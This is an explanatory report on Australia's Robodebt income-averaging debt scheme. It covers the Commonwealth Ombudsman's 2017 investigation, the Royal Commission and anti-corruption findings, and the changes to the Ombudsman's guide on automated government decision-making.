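# The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance on automated decision-making after Robodebt

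## What was Robodebt, and what could the Ombudsman do about it?

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have earned more than they had declared. The Department of Human Services (DHS), renamed Services Australia in 2019, ran it through its welfare program, Centrelink. The calculation behind the debts had no proper basis in law, and the government eventually cancelled the debts and refunded about 381,000 people.

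The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. It also maintains the government's main practical guide to automating administrative decisions, which dates from 2007. In 2017 the office investigated Robodebt, but its published report did not mention that the scheme's legality was in doubt. The scheme ran for another two and a half years.

### From tax record to debt notice

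DHS had compared its own records with those of the Australian Taxation Office for years before Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the report of the Ombudsman's investigation, describes the older practice. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and DHS investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread an annual income figure over the period of a debt, but only after trying every other way to find the person's actual income for that period.

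Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the checking. DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. In the online version that it launched in 2016, the Online Compliance Intervention, a case went like this:

1. The system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, it sent a letter giving the person 21 days to go online and "confirm" the tax-office information. Until 20 January 2017 the letter carried no telephone number.
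3. If the person had not gone online after 14 days, the system sent a reminder.
4. If the new due date also passed, the system divided the reported income evenly over the period for which the employer said the person had worked. It did the same when a person accepted the tax-office figure or left some fortnights blank.
5. It worked out the benefit again from those even amounts and issued a debt notice for any overpayment, in many cases with a 10 per cent "recovery fee" on top.

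Step 4 is income averaging. DHS used it on people who ignored the letter, people who never received it, and people who honestly confirmed that the annual total was right. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported on the scheme in July 2023. Her overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that averaging was common. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and by 27 January 2017 DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system. DHS could then take repayments out of a current benefit, seize a tax refund or use debt collectors.

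In the Ombudsman's guide, an *automated system* is a computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision-making process, whether it only does calculations for an official or issues the decision itself. *Business rules* are the written rules, drawn from law and policy, that such a system applies. "If the person does not reply by the due date, spread the income evenly" is a business rule, and a computer can follow it perfectly whether or not it is lawful. *Discretion* is a power to weigh the circumstances and choose among lawful outcomes. An officer has discretion when deciding whether to demand records from an employer, but not when subtracting one number from another. The recovery fee fell between these two cases. The law required it unless the person had a reasonable excuse for not providing information, so the officer had to judge the excuse but could not choose the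 outcome. At first, the online system added the fee automatically if the person did not respond.

### A worked example

This example is invented and uses simplified benefit rules. A person earns $26,000 over 13 fortnights, or $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, the person earns nothing, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The employer tells the tax office that the $26,000 relates to the whole financial year.

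Averaging divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150. The system then reasons as follows:

- income above the threshold: $1,000 − $150 = $850
- reduction in benefit: $850 × 0.5 = $425
- claimed overpayment: $425 × 13 fortnights = $5,525

The person owes none of it. A 10 per cent fee would bring the demand to $6,077.50, on total benefits of $6,500.

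If the employer had reported the exact dates of the 13 fortnights the person was employed, the system would have put $2,000 in each of them and nothing in the rest, and no debt would have appeared. But employers only had to give the financial year. Exact dates would not have fixed the problem for casual workers, because their pay varied from fortnight to fortnight while they were employed.

Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. In another invented example, someone on the same benefit all year earns nothing one fortnight and $300 the next. Their benefit should fall by $75 every second fortnight, but their average income is $150 a fortnight, exactly at the threshold, so averaging removes the reduction. Glenn noted that averaging helped some people and overstated the debts of others. DHS had not modelled how many people were in each group.

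One complaint in his report resembles the first example. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved, claimed unemployment benefit and told Centrelink that she had stopped work. The tax-office data showed her in that job for the entire financial year. The system averaged her pay across the whole year and produced a debt of $5,874.53. By then the business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips from it. A debt collector demanded immediate payment in December 2016. DHS later cut the debt to zero.

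### Why this was a legal fault as well

Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, not their average income over the year, because the payments exist to support people in fortnights when they earn little or nothing. In the worked example, the person had no income in each benefit fortnight, so the full $500 was payable regardless of what they had earned six months earlier.

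DHS also had to be satisfied that a debt existed before it could recover money. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, told the Law Society Journal that nobody can be satisfied of a debt for a particular past fortnight by averaging an annual figure. Robodebt made recipients disprove the result, for periods going back up to five years, but at the start of the scheme DHS's website told people to keep payslips for six months.

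The Department of Social Services (DSS), which is responsible for social security policy and law, had a limited defence. One of its lawyers advised in 2017 that DHS could act on averaged income as a last resort, if a person had been given the chance to reply and had not done so. Agencies sometimes have to decide on incomplete records, but a person's silence is not evidence that they earned the same amount every fortnight, especially when the letter went to an old address. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior counsel, advised in September 2019 that an average could support a debt only alongside further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods exactly matching those the employer had declared. On that advice, averaging is lawful for a steady wage between known dates, but Robodebt used it far more widely.

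### The scheme from 2014 to the settlements

DHS staff proposed the idea in 2014. Late that year DSS's in-house lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and a brief to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the law would need to change. Holmes found that the proposal Cabinet approved the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The measure went into the May 2015 budget as the largest part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

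DHS ran pilots in 2015 and then a version in which staff did the averaging by hand. The online system started in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases. In September DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, and by December the press was running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debt from a debt collector. There were reports of a young man's suicide. DHS paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported that April.

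About four out of five reviews under the scheme came after the public outcry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 from early 2017 onwards, under two later versions of the program. In this later period, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered individual decisions, set aside a number of averaged debts. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in each case but otherwise continued the program.

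Deanna Amato's 2019 Federal Court challenge to her debt brought Robodebt to an end. The Solicitor-General's advice left the government without a case, and on 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. On 27 November the court made consent orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, on terms both sides had accepted and without a contested trial. The Ombudsman's 2021 report on the refunds, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), summarises the central declaration that averaged tax-office income could not satisfy a decision-maker that Ms Amato owed a debt under the Social Security Act. The orders settled only her debt, but the reasoning applied to everyone else's. The Commonwealth admitted this in a class action, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records.

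On 29 May 2020 the government said it would refund repayments on all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it later reduced the unpaid debts to zero. It settled the class action in November 2020 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported on 7 July 2023. Its hearings brought out thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen, which led to a second settlement. Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The second settlement is worth up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation, and the last payments should go out by the end of July 2028.

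The court's totals are the most reliable. The Commonwealth unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. Holmes gives $746 million refunded and $1.751 billion written off. The written-off figure is so close to the court's $1.763 billion that it probably covers all the averaged debts, paid and unpaid, so adding Holmes's two figures would count the refunded money twice.

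### The Ombudsman's powers in 2017

Parliament set up the Commonwealth Ombudsman under the Ombudsman Act 1976 to investigate the administrative actions of federal officials. The office covers nearly all federal agencies and the contractors that deliver services for them. According to Fellows's briefing for members of parliament, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, the exceptions include the intelligence agencies and the tax office, which has its own ombudsman. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could therefore examine what DHS did with the income data, but not the tax office's role in supplying it.

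Most of the Ombudsman's work starts with a complaint. The office received 241 complaints about the online system's debts between November 2016 and January 2017. But a complaint usually leads to an answer about one person's case. The Ombudsman can examine a fault that affects a whole program by opening an own-motion investigation, which needs no complainant. The Ombudsman chooses the subject and scope, and no minister can dictate these or the conclusion. Staff then collect documents, question the agency and draw on the complaints they already hold. In 2017 they also visited DHS and met welfare groups and legal advocates. The Ombudsman then publishes findings and recommendations. The 2017 report included the agencies' responses in an appendix.

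The Ombudsman can decide what an investigation leaves out. When the office investigated the refunds in 2020, it excluded the question of whether averaging had been lawful, to avoid interfering with court cases then under way.

In 2017 the Ombudsman had several legal ways to get documents from agencies. Under section 8 of the Act, it could ask an agency for information, but the agency faced no penalty for refusing or answering incompletely. Under section 9, it could issue a formal notice, and ignoring one was an offence. Under section 14, its staff could enter an agency's premises at a time arranged with the agency, but no one there had to help them find anything.

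The office had more limited power to act on its conclusions. It may recommend a remedy, but according to a document released by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it cannot "direct an action or outcome" or make an agency follow its advice. It also cannot give a binding ruling on the law. If it had written that it doubted the legality of averaging, DHS could still have continued the practice, because a declaration like the one in *Amato* had to come from a court. However, sections 10A and 11 of the Act, which the list of recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) refers to, allowed the Ombudsman to refer a question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal or to recommend that someone else do so.

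The Ombudsman cannot give orders. It depends on knowing the facts and being believed, so its choice among those powers matters. In 2017 it asked DHS for its documents, including legal advice, under section 8, but did not issue a notice under section 9.

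## What went wrong in the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation?

Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, published his office's report on Robodebt on 10 April 2017. In a draft dated a month earlier, his staff had concluded that the law did not authorise the averaging. Glenn left that conclusion out, and most of his published criticism concerned letters, customer service and planning.

### The published report

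The investigation covered debts from the online system, but not DHS's wider debt recovery or its use of debt collectors. Glenn did not comment on the policy reasons for the scheme.

Glenn wrote that his office had examined the business rules and was "satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate" (the OCI is the online system), "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time" of the decision. This was true in the narrow sense that the system did its sums correctly, but the invented $5,525 debt in the worked example would also count as accurate by this test. Glenn did acknowledge that incomplete information could affect the amount of a debt.

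Glenn's case studies show how large the effect could be. DHS first put five debts at about $16,200 in total and later cut them to about $1,200. One belonged to Mr S, a casual security guard who accepted the annual tax-office figure because it was correct. The system averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which DHS later reduced to zero. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter them online. Her debt fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 after a DHS specialist used the payslips. People who complain are not a representative sample, and Glenn suggested that DHS test a sizeable number of debts, including those of people who had never replied.

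He also rejected press reports of a 20 per cent "error rate". About a fifth of the people who received a letter turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy, and the share had been similar under the older manual process. This comparison is weak evidence about averaging because it leaves out people who never explained the discrepancy, whose income the system averaged by default.

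Elsewhere Glenn was more critical. He thought it was unreasonable and unfair to make people find evidence from several years earlier when DHS had stopped using its own powers to get it from employers. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 press release, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, he said that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. DHS agreed to all eight of his recommendations, which included clearer letters with a warning about averaging, more help with evidence, a review of some recovery fees, and a full evaluation before DHS expanded the system. He did not recommend that DHS establish that averaging was lawful.

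### The requests for legal advice

The office had raised the legal question before it formally opened the investigation. On 6 January 2017 DHS staff demonstrated the system to investigators and told them that averaging was not new. Louise Macleod, the acting senior assistant ombudsman, noted two tasks afterwards: to get from DHS the provision that it said allowed averaging, and to ask the office's own counsel about the legislation. Her notes are among the documents that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) quotes in its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Five kinds of document mattered most in the weeks that followed:

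| Document | What it contained | What the Ombudsman received |
|---|---|---|
| DHS brief to ministers, February 2015 | DSS's view that the scheme needed new legislation | DHS sent it on 20 January |
| DHS legal advices, 2015 | Advice on the review process, not on how to calculate income | DHS sent them on 24 January |
| DSS legal advice, December 2014 | A warning that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation | DSS left it out on 23 February and sent it on 1 March |
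| Instructions for the 2014 advice | A description of the proposal that the lawyers had assessed | DSS did not send them |
| DSS legal advice, January 2017 | Support for averaging as a "last resort" | DSS sent it on 23 February |

DHS had no advice on the legality of the process as a whole, as its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, pointed out in an internal email on 23 January. She listed the open questions, including whether DHS could lawfully average income when it had no other information, and recommended a full review. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the program, apparently decided against one. The Ombudsman's staff noticed that the advice they had received assumed a person made each decision. After a meeting on 3 February, DHS recorded its next task as finding any advice that "the department thinks would be useful" to the investigation. Its lawyers chose the documents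 they had already sent.

DSS did have advice on averaging. On 15 January, the day before their first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, its officials circulated the 2014 warning among themselves. Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary responsible for social security policy, led her department's side of the meeting and did not mention the advice.

Also on 16 January, a DSS official asked one of the department's lawyers about averaging as a last resort. The lawyer later told the NACC that she vaguely remembered talk of needing to find a legal basis for it. On 24 January she advised that DHS could use averaging in this way. She gave this advice "on a general basis", without details of what data DHS was using or for what period.

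On 19 February Macleod asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, in the past or for the current scheme. The staff preparing the reply first thought this covered only advice on last-resort averaging, and proposed sending just the 2017 advice. Two DSS lawyers disagreed. One added that the request was informal, and that a formal notice would leave DSS very few grounds for withholding anything. The staff gave way and drafted a reply with both advices attached. But at 4:10 pm on 23 February Wilson approved a reply, and eleven minutes later DSS sent the Ombudsman only the 2017 advice.

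Macleod already had the 2015 brief to ministers, so she knew that DSS had once thought new legislation was necessary. She asked for that advice and any related notes or emails. On 1 March DSS sent both legal advices. In a covering explanation, it wrote that DHS had taken DSS's concerns into account and adjusted the process, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, in which averaging was not a last resort.

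The explanation was false, because both the 2014 proposal and the later scheme gave people a chance to respond and averaged the income of those who did not. In their first draft, DSS staff had admitted that they did not know whether DHS had changed the proposal or DSS had misunderstood it. Catherine Halbert, a senior DSS official who had not taken part in the decisive discussions in 2015, replied that both had happened. A colleague then turned her comment into a firm statement.

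### The drafts and the missing conclusion

Macleod's team sent DHS an outline of the report on 30 January. A DHS manager told his colleagues that this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He explained that the investigators were short of time and could often copy and paste whatever wording DHS suggested. Jonathan Hutson, another senior official, wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He even objected to words like "improve", because they implied that something was wrong with the system. Golightly complained that the investigators were relying on newspapers instead of evidence. She sent DHS's comments to colleagues after 2 am on 3 February.

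Agencies normally, and fairly, correct factual errors in drafts about them, but these officials also wanted to change the conclusions. Some of their themes appear in the published text, where Glenn refers to "confusion and inaccuracy" in public statements by journalists and others, though he blames this on DHS's poor consultation. He also thanks DHS for its cooperation.

In an appendix to the 10 March draft, Macleod and her legal team explained how the system averaged income and what was wrong with the method. They concluded that neither statute nor the policy manual DHS relied on authorised it. Glenn published the report without this text. Macleod told the Royal Commission that she could not persuade him to include her team's concerns about averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*. The NACC describes the removal as unexplained.

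### The Royal Commission's criticism

Holmes made findings against both the departments and the Ombudsman's office.

She found that Wilson and Halbert had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. She based the finding about Wilson on the silence at the January meeting, the false explanation of 1 March, and the missing instructions, which she thought Wilson had deliberately withheld to hide the falsehood. She also found that the 2017 legal advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. During the hearings, Macleod saw emails about the scheme's possible illegality that DHS had never given her office. The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice* (2023) reported that Macleod said this showed the department "weren't participating in good faith".

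Holmes did not accept that this excused the office. She found that Glenn had taken none of the steps open to him to get the legal question resolved, and that even without a resolution he should have published the draft text on legality. *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023), which cites her report and appeared on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, criticises a "passive investigative approach" that left Robodebt's victims to depend on the courts. The correspondence supports this criticism, since the office let DHS judge which legal advice was relevant and kept to voluntary requests even after DSS had given it an incomplete answer. Holmes also recommended that the office keep a log of its communications with agencies during such investigations.

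She concluded that the report's "abstention from comment and a lack of clarity" had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Because an independent watchdog had examined the system, called its debts accurate and asked mainly for better communication, a reader could reasonably assume that it had found no serious legal problem. In 2026, the NACC still summarised the 2017 report as a determination that the system was operating consistently with the legislation.

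Holmes found that the report was "a shield against criticism from advocacy groups, the media and political opponents" for ministers and officials who wanted the scheme to continue. It gave them an answer to each of the main complaints. Critics said the debts were wrong, but the Ombudsman was satisfied that they were accurate. He had also said that the 20 per cent error rate critics cited was a misreading, and that it was "entirely reasonable and appropriate" to ask people to explain discrepancies. DHS resumed the program, and Holmes judged that the investigation had done "more harm than good".

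### How much did the deception matter?

Glenn gave evidence to the Royal Commission in March 2023. DHS had misled his office by withholding key documents, but he had doubts at the time about the advice it provided. He accepted that he should therefore have referred the department to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

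That concession fits the dates. The office received the brief to ministers on 20 January and the 2014 legal advice on 1 March. Nine days later it had a draft conclusion that averaging was unlawful, so anything else the departments concealed did not stop it from reaching the right answer.

The deception probably made that answer easier to drop. By March, two departments were telling Glenn that averaging was an old practice, that DHS had dealt with the earlier legal concerns, and that recent legal advice supported it. If the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal, it would have been weak evidence against the scheme. Holmes thought the office could not have known this claim was false without the instructions that DSS withheld. The NACC disagreed because the draft appendix described the averaging process precisely and identified its faults.

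The NACC's argument is more convincing, because the office could also have tested the "last resort" claim against facts it already had. Glenn's own report lists among the scheme's main efficiencies that DHS no longer asked employers for information. DHS applied the method automatically when a letter went unanswered, so it was not a last resort.

The tribunal might not have settled the matter quickly. In January a brief for DHS's chief counsel described one tribunal decision against averaging and another that accepted it where payroll records were unavailable. But on 8 March the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt or its amount. A DHS lawyer recommended on 24 March that the department accept the ruling and not appeal. The next day an official warned that leaving another tribunal loss uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". A referral that month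 would have gone to a tribunal that was already starting to rule against averaging. Glenn could also have published his staff's conclusion without help from the tribunal or the departments.

### The corruption findings of March 2026

The NACC examined the same events to decide whether the people referred to it had engaged in corrupt conduct, which it found could include intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It applied the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court uses. It found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in 2017. It also found against Mark Withnell, a DHS official, but for misleading DSS in 2015. It cleared the other four, including Halbert. It thought she had probably pieced together her mistaken account of 2015 from a colleague's email and other records.

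The deputy commissioner's investigation made a narrower case against Wilson than Holmes did. He did not think that Wilson had misled anyone on 16 January, since the meeting was only about the scope of the inquiry. He also thought that she had probably never considered whether the 2014 instructions were relevant. The remaining case against her concerned the omission of the advice from the reply of 23 February, and the false explanation of 1 March.

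The explanation of 1 March led the NACC to infer that Wilson had left out the 2014 advice in order to mislead. The omission alone might have been innocent, since Wilson was not a lawyer and her own staff had at first read the request narrowly. She could not remember removing the advice, but conceded that she probably had. Wilson testified that she had dropped her legal objections in 2015 because she believed that the scheme would not use averaging at all. Yet she approved a letter in which DSS said that it had dropped them because it understood that averaging would be a last resort. The NACC inferred that she knew the letter was misleading. It suggested that her motive was to avoid blame, much of which would fall on her if the Ombudsman found the scheme invalid.

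Wilson denied any intent to mislead. Her lawyers argued that she had relied on her staff's drafting and had little time to check it. They pointed out that she had sought legal advice as soon as she learned about the averaging, which they said someone planning a cover-up would be unlikely to do. The deputy commissioner replied that an official who had just discovered such a deception by DHS would have been outraged and reported it to her superior. Wilson had instead joined DHS the next day in presenting a united front. This part of his reasoning is weaker, since people react to bad news at work in many ways. The conflict between her account of 2015 and the letter she approved is harder to explain.

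The NACC did not refer either case to prosecutors. Key admissions and statements from its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and it considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### The follow-up reports

The Ombudsman's office returned to the scheme twice. In April 2019 Michael Manthorpe, then the Ombudsman, reported on whether DHS and DSS had carried out the eight recommendations from 2017 and whether these had worked. He found "significant progress", according to a press release (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). DHS was still raising debts based on averaging, but the inquiry started from the 2017 recommendations, none of which concerned the legal basis of averaging.

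The 2021 report on the refunds recorded the declaration in *Amato*, but the office gave no view of its own on legality because it had left that question out of the investigation.

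## What does the Guide tell agencies to do, and how has it changed?

The current edition of the Guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), is 61 pages long and includes a checklist of about 100 questions. In 2004, the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, gave the Attorney-General 27 principles for automating decisions. In the council's view, a computer should generally make a decision by itself only if the decision requires no discretion. Otherwise it should help an official to decide. A working group from several agencies built on these principles in the first edition of the Guide, which it published in February 2007, eight years before the Robodebt pilots began.

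The Ombudsman's office, the Attorney-General's Department and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) updated the Guide in 2019 and again in March 2025. The OAIC is the federal privacy and freedom-of-information regulator.

There was probably no 2024 edition, although *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, cites one in a list that also misdates the Royal Commission's report by a month. The March 2025 text carries a 2024 copyright line, so the department may have been citing a draft of it. Nothing appears to have replaced the 2025 edition. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, was still referring agencies to it in March 2026.

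### What an agency should do

Under the 2025 edition, an agency should not automate an action if doing so would breach administrative law, privacy law or human rights obligations, make decisions less accurate, or significantly undermine public confidence in government. The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more scrutiny the system needs.

The agency also needs legal authority both to make the decision and to have a computer make it. A law that allows automation should name a position, such as the secretary of a department, that has ultimate responsibility for the result.

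The Ombudsman defines discretion broadly, to cover a choice between options, a judgement such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person", and any provision that requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of something before acting. The courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, so the Guide advises agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have sought independent external legal advice. The main danger is that a program applies a fixed rule where the law requires someone to weigh the individual case, which lawyers call fettering a discretion.

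The Guide says agencies should check data from other organisations where possible and give people a chance to dispute it. It also says designers should work out which facts are likely to change or be unreliable, and make the system prompt for newer information before it reaches a decision.

The most exacting advice concerns business rules. Suppose a team wants to program the rule "if the person does not reply by the due date, spread the income evenly". Under the Guide, it should:

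1. Write the rule in language that people outside IT can understand.
2. Attach the section of the Act that authorises it.
3. Check any policy manual it relied on against the Act, because policy cannot override legislation.
4. Have the policy owner, in this case DSS, verify that the law authorises the rule.
5. Run test cases to which the right answer is already known, with the policy owner in charge.
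6. Test again after every change to the system, and keep old versions of the rule if the agency may need them for backdated decisions.

The invented worker who earned $26,000 in half a year would make a good test case for step 5, because the correct debt is zero but the averaging rule produces $5,525.

Once the system is running, it should automatically keep an audit trail that records each point in a decision and that users cannot alter. The agency should give the person affected reasons in plain English, covering the facts found, the evidence for them and the legal power, and explain how to challenge the result. The person should be able to ask a staff member to review the decision, and then go to the Ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. If someone could suffer for not responding, the agency has to explain clearly what will happen and offer help by telephone as well as online. It should also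 monitor the system throughout its life, using complaints and other data.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

Much of this advice was already in the 2019 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* of that year. These are the main changes:

| Subject | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to automate | "Beyond doubt" only if legislation specifically enables it | That sentence is gone; the system must comply with both the authority for the decision and the authority to automate it |
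| Discretion | Pay particular attention to it; get external legal advice "where necessary" | Avoid automating it before seeking independent external legal advice |
| Business rules | Mirror the legislation or policy; cite a section of the Act or a paragraph of a manual | Mirror the legislation; check any policy source against it; cite the section |
| Mass errors | No specific advice | Before launch, plan how to suspend decisions, remake them or grant large-scale waivers |
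| Notice of automation | Publish simple information on a website | Also inform people when a system makes decisions that materially affect their rights |
| Reasons | A printout of the outcome "may not be sufficient" | It "would not be sufficient" |
| AI | International and Australian ethics principles | Adds the government's 2024 policy on its own use of AI |

The 2025 edition drops the plain warning that only legislation puts an agency's authority to automate beyond doubt, though agencies still need that authority. The omission looks more like careless editing than a change of mind. The next sentence still begins "The construction of such an authorisation", but the 2025 edition no longer mentions an authorisation before it.

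The 2025 advice on discretion is firmer, but it omits some useful detail from the 2019 edition. That edition listed questions the courts had left open, including whether an agency may automate a discretion if the program can only help the person, or if the person gets advance notice, can make submissions and can ask for a human decision. The 2019 checklist also included a question about whether the designers had marked every point of discretion as needing human input. In 2025 the Ombudsman replaced it with questions about legal advice. A question about fettering remains elsewhere in the checklist, but the emphasis has moved from designing the system properly to getting a lawyer's opinion on it. The 2025 text is also inconsistent, because a later passage still recommends outside advice only "where necessary".

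The changes to business rules are a clear improvement and directly relevant to Robodebt, where DHS relied on a policy manual for averaging. But the checklist does not fully match the updated main text. Under one question, automated decisions can still be authorised by "law, policy or procedure", although another question is specifically about legislation.

Much of the other new material concerns AI. The 2024 policy requires agencies to name officials accountable for carrying it out and to publish a statement on how they use AI. Most of this would not have applied to Robodebt, which used a fixed rule, because the definition of AI that the Ombudsman quotes covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The 2025 edition also mentions new privacy-policy duties that start on 10 December 2026.

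The 2025 edition never mentions the Royal Commission or uses the word "Robodebt", and refers to the scheme only by citing the Ombudsman's own work. A footnote, carried over from 2019, cites recommendations 2, 3 and 5 of the 2017 report as examples of clear communication with people who might not respond. The reading list includes that report, the 2019 follow-up and a 2018 paper on the same system, *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, but not the office's 2021 report on the refunds, which recorded the declaration in *Amato*.

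The advice in the footnote is sensible, but the Guide nowhere states that Robodebt was unlawful, and it cites the 2017 investigation as a source of good practice.

### Robodebt and the checklist

Robodebt clearly fails the test of whether the business rules are "authorised by the law and verified as such by the policy owner". No section of the Act authorised the averaging, and lawyers at DSS, the policy owner, had warned about it in 2014.

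It fails on several other points:

- **Legal ambiguity.** Agencies should resolve it before they automate, but in January 2017 DHS still had no advice on whether the process as a whole was lawful.
- **Unreliable data.** DHS relied on annual income figures without getting payroll records to fill the gaps.
- **Testing.** A test case with irregular work and a known answer would have exposed the fault.
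- **Access to help.** At first the letters carried no telephone number.

DHS could have honestly ticked other boxes. It sent a letter before it made a decision, and people could have their debts reviewed. It also had authority to automate. According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has let computers make decisions under social security law since 2001, for any purpose for which an officer could make them. That power covers who or what makes the decision, so it does not make an unlawful calculation lawful. An audit trail doesn't either, since a system can record every step of a calculation that has no basis in law.

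A determined agency could also have marked as met some checklist items that Robodebt should fail. From January 2017, DHS could have cited DSS's legal advice as verification by the policy owner, even though the advice supported averaging only as a last resort. It could have cited its manual and its long use of averaging as authority in "policy or procedure". After April 2017, it could have answered the question about accuracy by quoting the Ombudsman's report. The agency fills in the checklist itself, and the Guide does not require anyone outside the agency to check the answers.

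The new advice on discretion is the change most likely to have made a difference to Robodebt. DHS had to be satisfied that a debt existed before it could recover money, which makes the decision discretionary under the Guide's definition. DHS would therefore have needed to seek independent external advice before launching the system, whereas DSS relied on its own lawyers in 2014 and 2017.

Outside lawyers would have been less exposed to the pressure that Holmes thought influenced the 2017 advice. But an agency could give them instructions with as little detail as those for the 2017 advice, or claim that its system only does arithmetic and exercises no discretion. The Guide also does not require the agency to publish the advice or show it to the Ombudsman.

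The section on mass errors has a similar weakness. The Ombudsman says it is critical that agencies remain willing to correct such errors when they find them. DHS was willing to correct single debts after the tribunal set them aside, but it did not accept that the same error affected the rest. A plan for suspending or waiving hundreds of thousands of debts would have been useful in late 2019, but DHS probably would not have used it before then.

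### What force does the Guide have?

The Ombudsman states that the items in the checklist "are not mandatory and are not intended to be comprehensive". Likewise, the page *Automated decision-making* on Australian Government Architecture, the government's digital policy website, says that federal bodies are "encouraged to apply" the Guide to all digital investments involving automated decisions. Some of the advice restates duties that already bind agencies, such as those in the Privacy Act, but ignoring the rest has no legal consequence in itself.

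Robodebt is evidence that a guide is not enough, because DHS had access to the 2007 edition and the council's principles throughout the scheme's design. The 2025 edition is more demanding than the 2019 edition in several places, but it has the same legal status.

The Guide has a more practical role in the drafting of new legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), a note for officials who commission bills, lists the Guide as further reading but sets a stricter rule, that "express legislative authority is required" if a system makes a decision under legislation. Officials have to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they instruct the drafters, and should get its advice if the system may exercise discretion. The bill must name a human position with ultimate responsibility. Senate committees then examine whether the system could apply fixed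 criteria to decisions that officials should make case by case.

An earlier version of the note, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), described a safeguard even more relevant to Robodebt. Whoever arranged for the system would usually have a duty under the legislation to take reasonable steps to ensure that a person could validly have made the same decisions. A computer could not validly have raised Ms Amato's debt from averaged income, because an official could not have done so. The 2026 version omits this description and refers officials to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements.

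The note is advice about new legislation. DHS already had section 6A, so it did not need a new law to automate its debt decisions, and a check when new laws are drafted would not have caught the scheme.

### What agencies publish about their systems

The OAIC's review, published in January 2026, gives some evidence of what agencies do in practice. It found 64 federal statutes that allow automated decisions and 23 agencies that could use those powers. In October 2025 the OAIC checked whether fairly simple searches of the agencies' websites would show an ordinary member of the public if an agency was using automation. It also read the agencies' AI statements and their plans under the Information Publication Scheme, the part of the Freedom of Information Act that requires agencies to publish how they make decisions affecting the public.

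Four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they used automated decision-making: the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments responsible for veterans and for health. Another nine (39 per cent) mentioned it without confirming they used it, and ten (43 per cent) did not mention it. No agency had published a policy or guidelines on the subject. One mentioned a governance policy for automated decisions, but the reviewers could not find it on the agency's website.

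An agency may have the power to automate and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask agencies whether they used it, so these figures do not show that 19 agencies were hiding something. Of the ten silent agencies, nine showed no sign of using automation. The summary counts two agencies that probably used automation without disclosing it, but the results for individual agencies suggest three.

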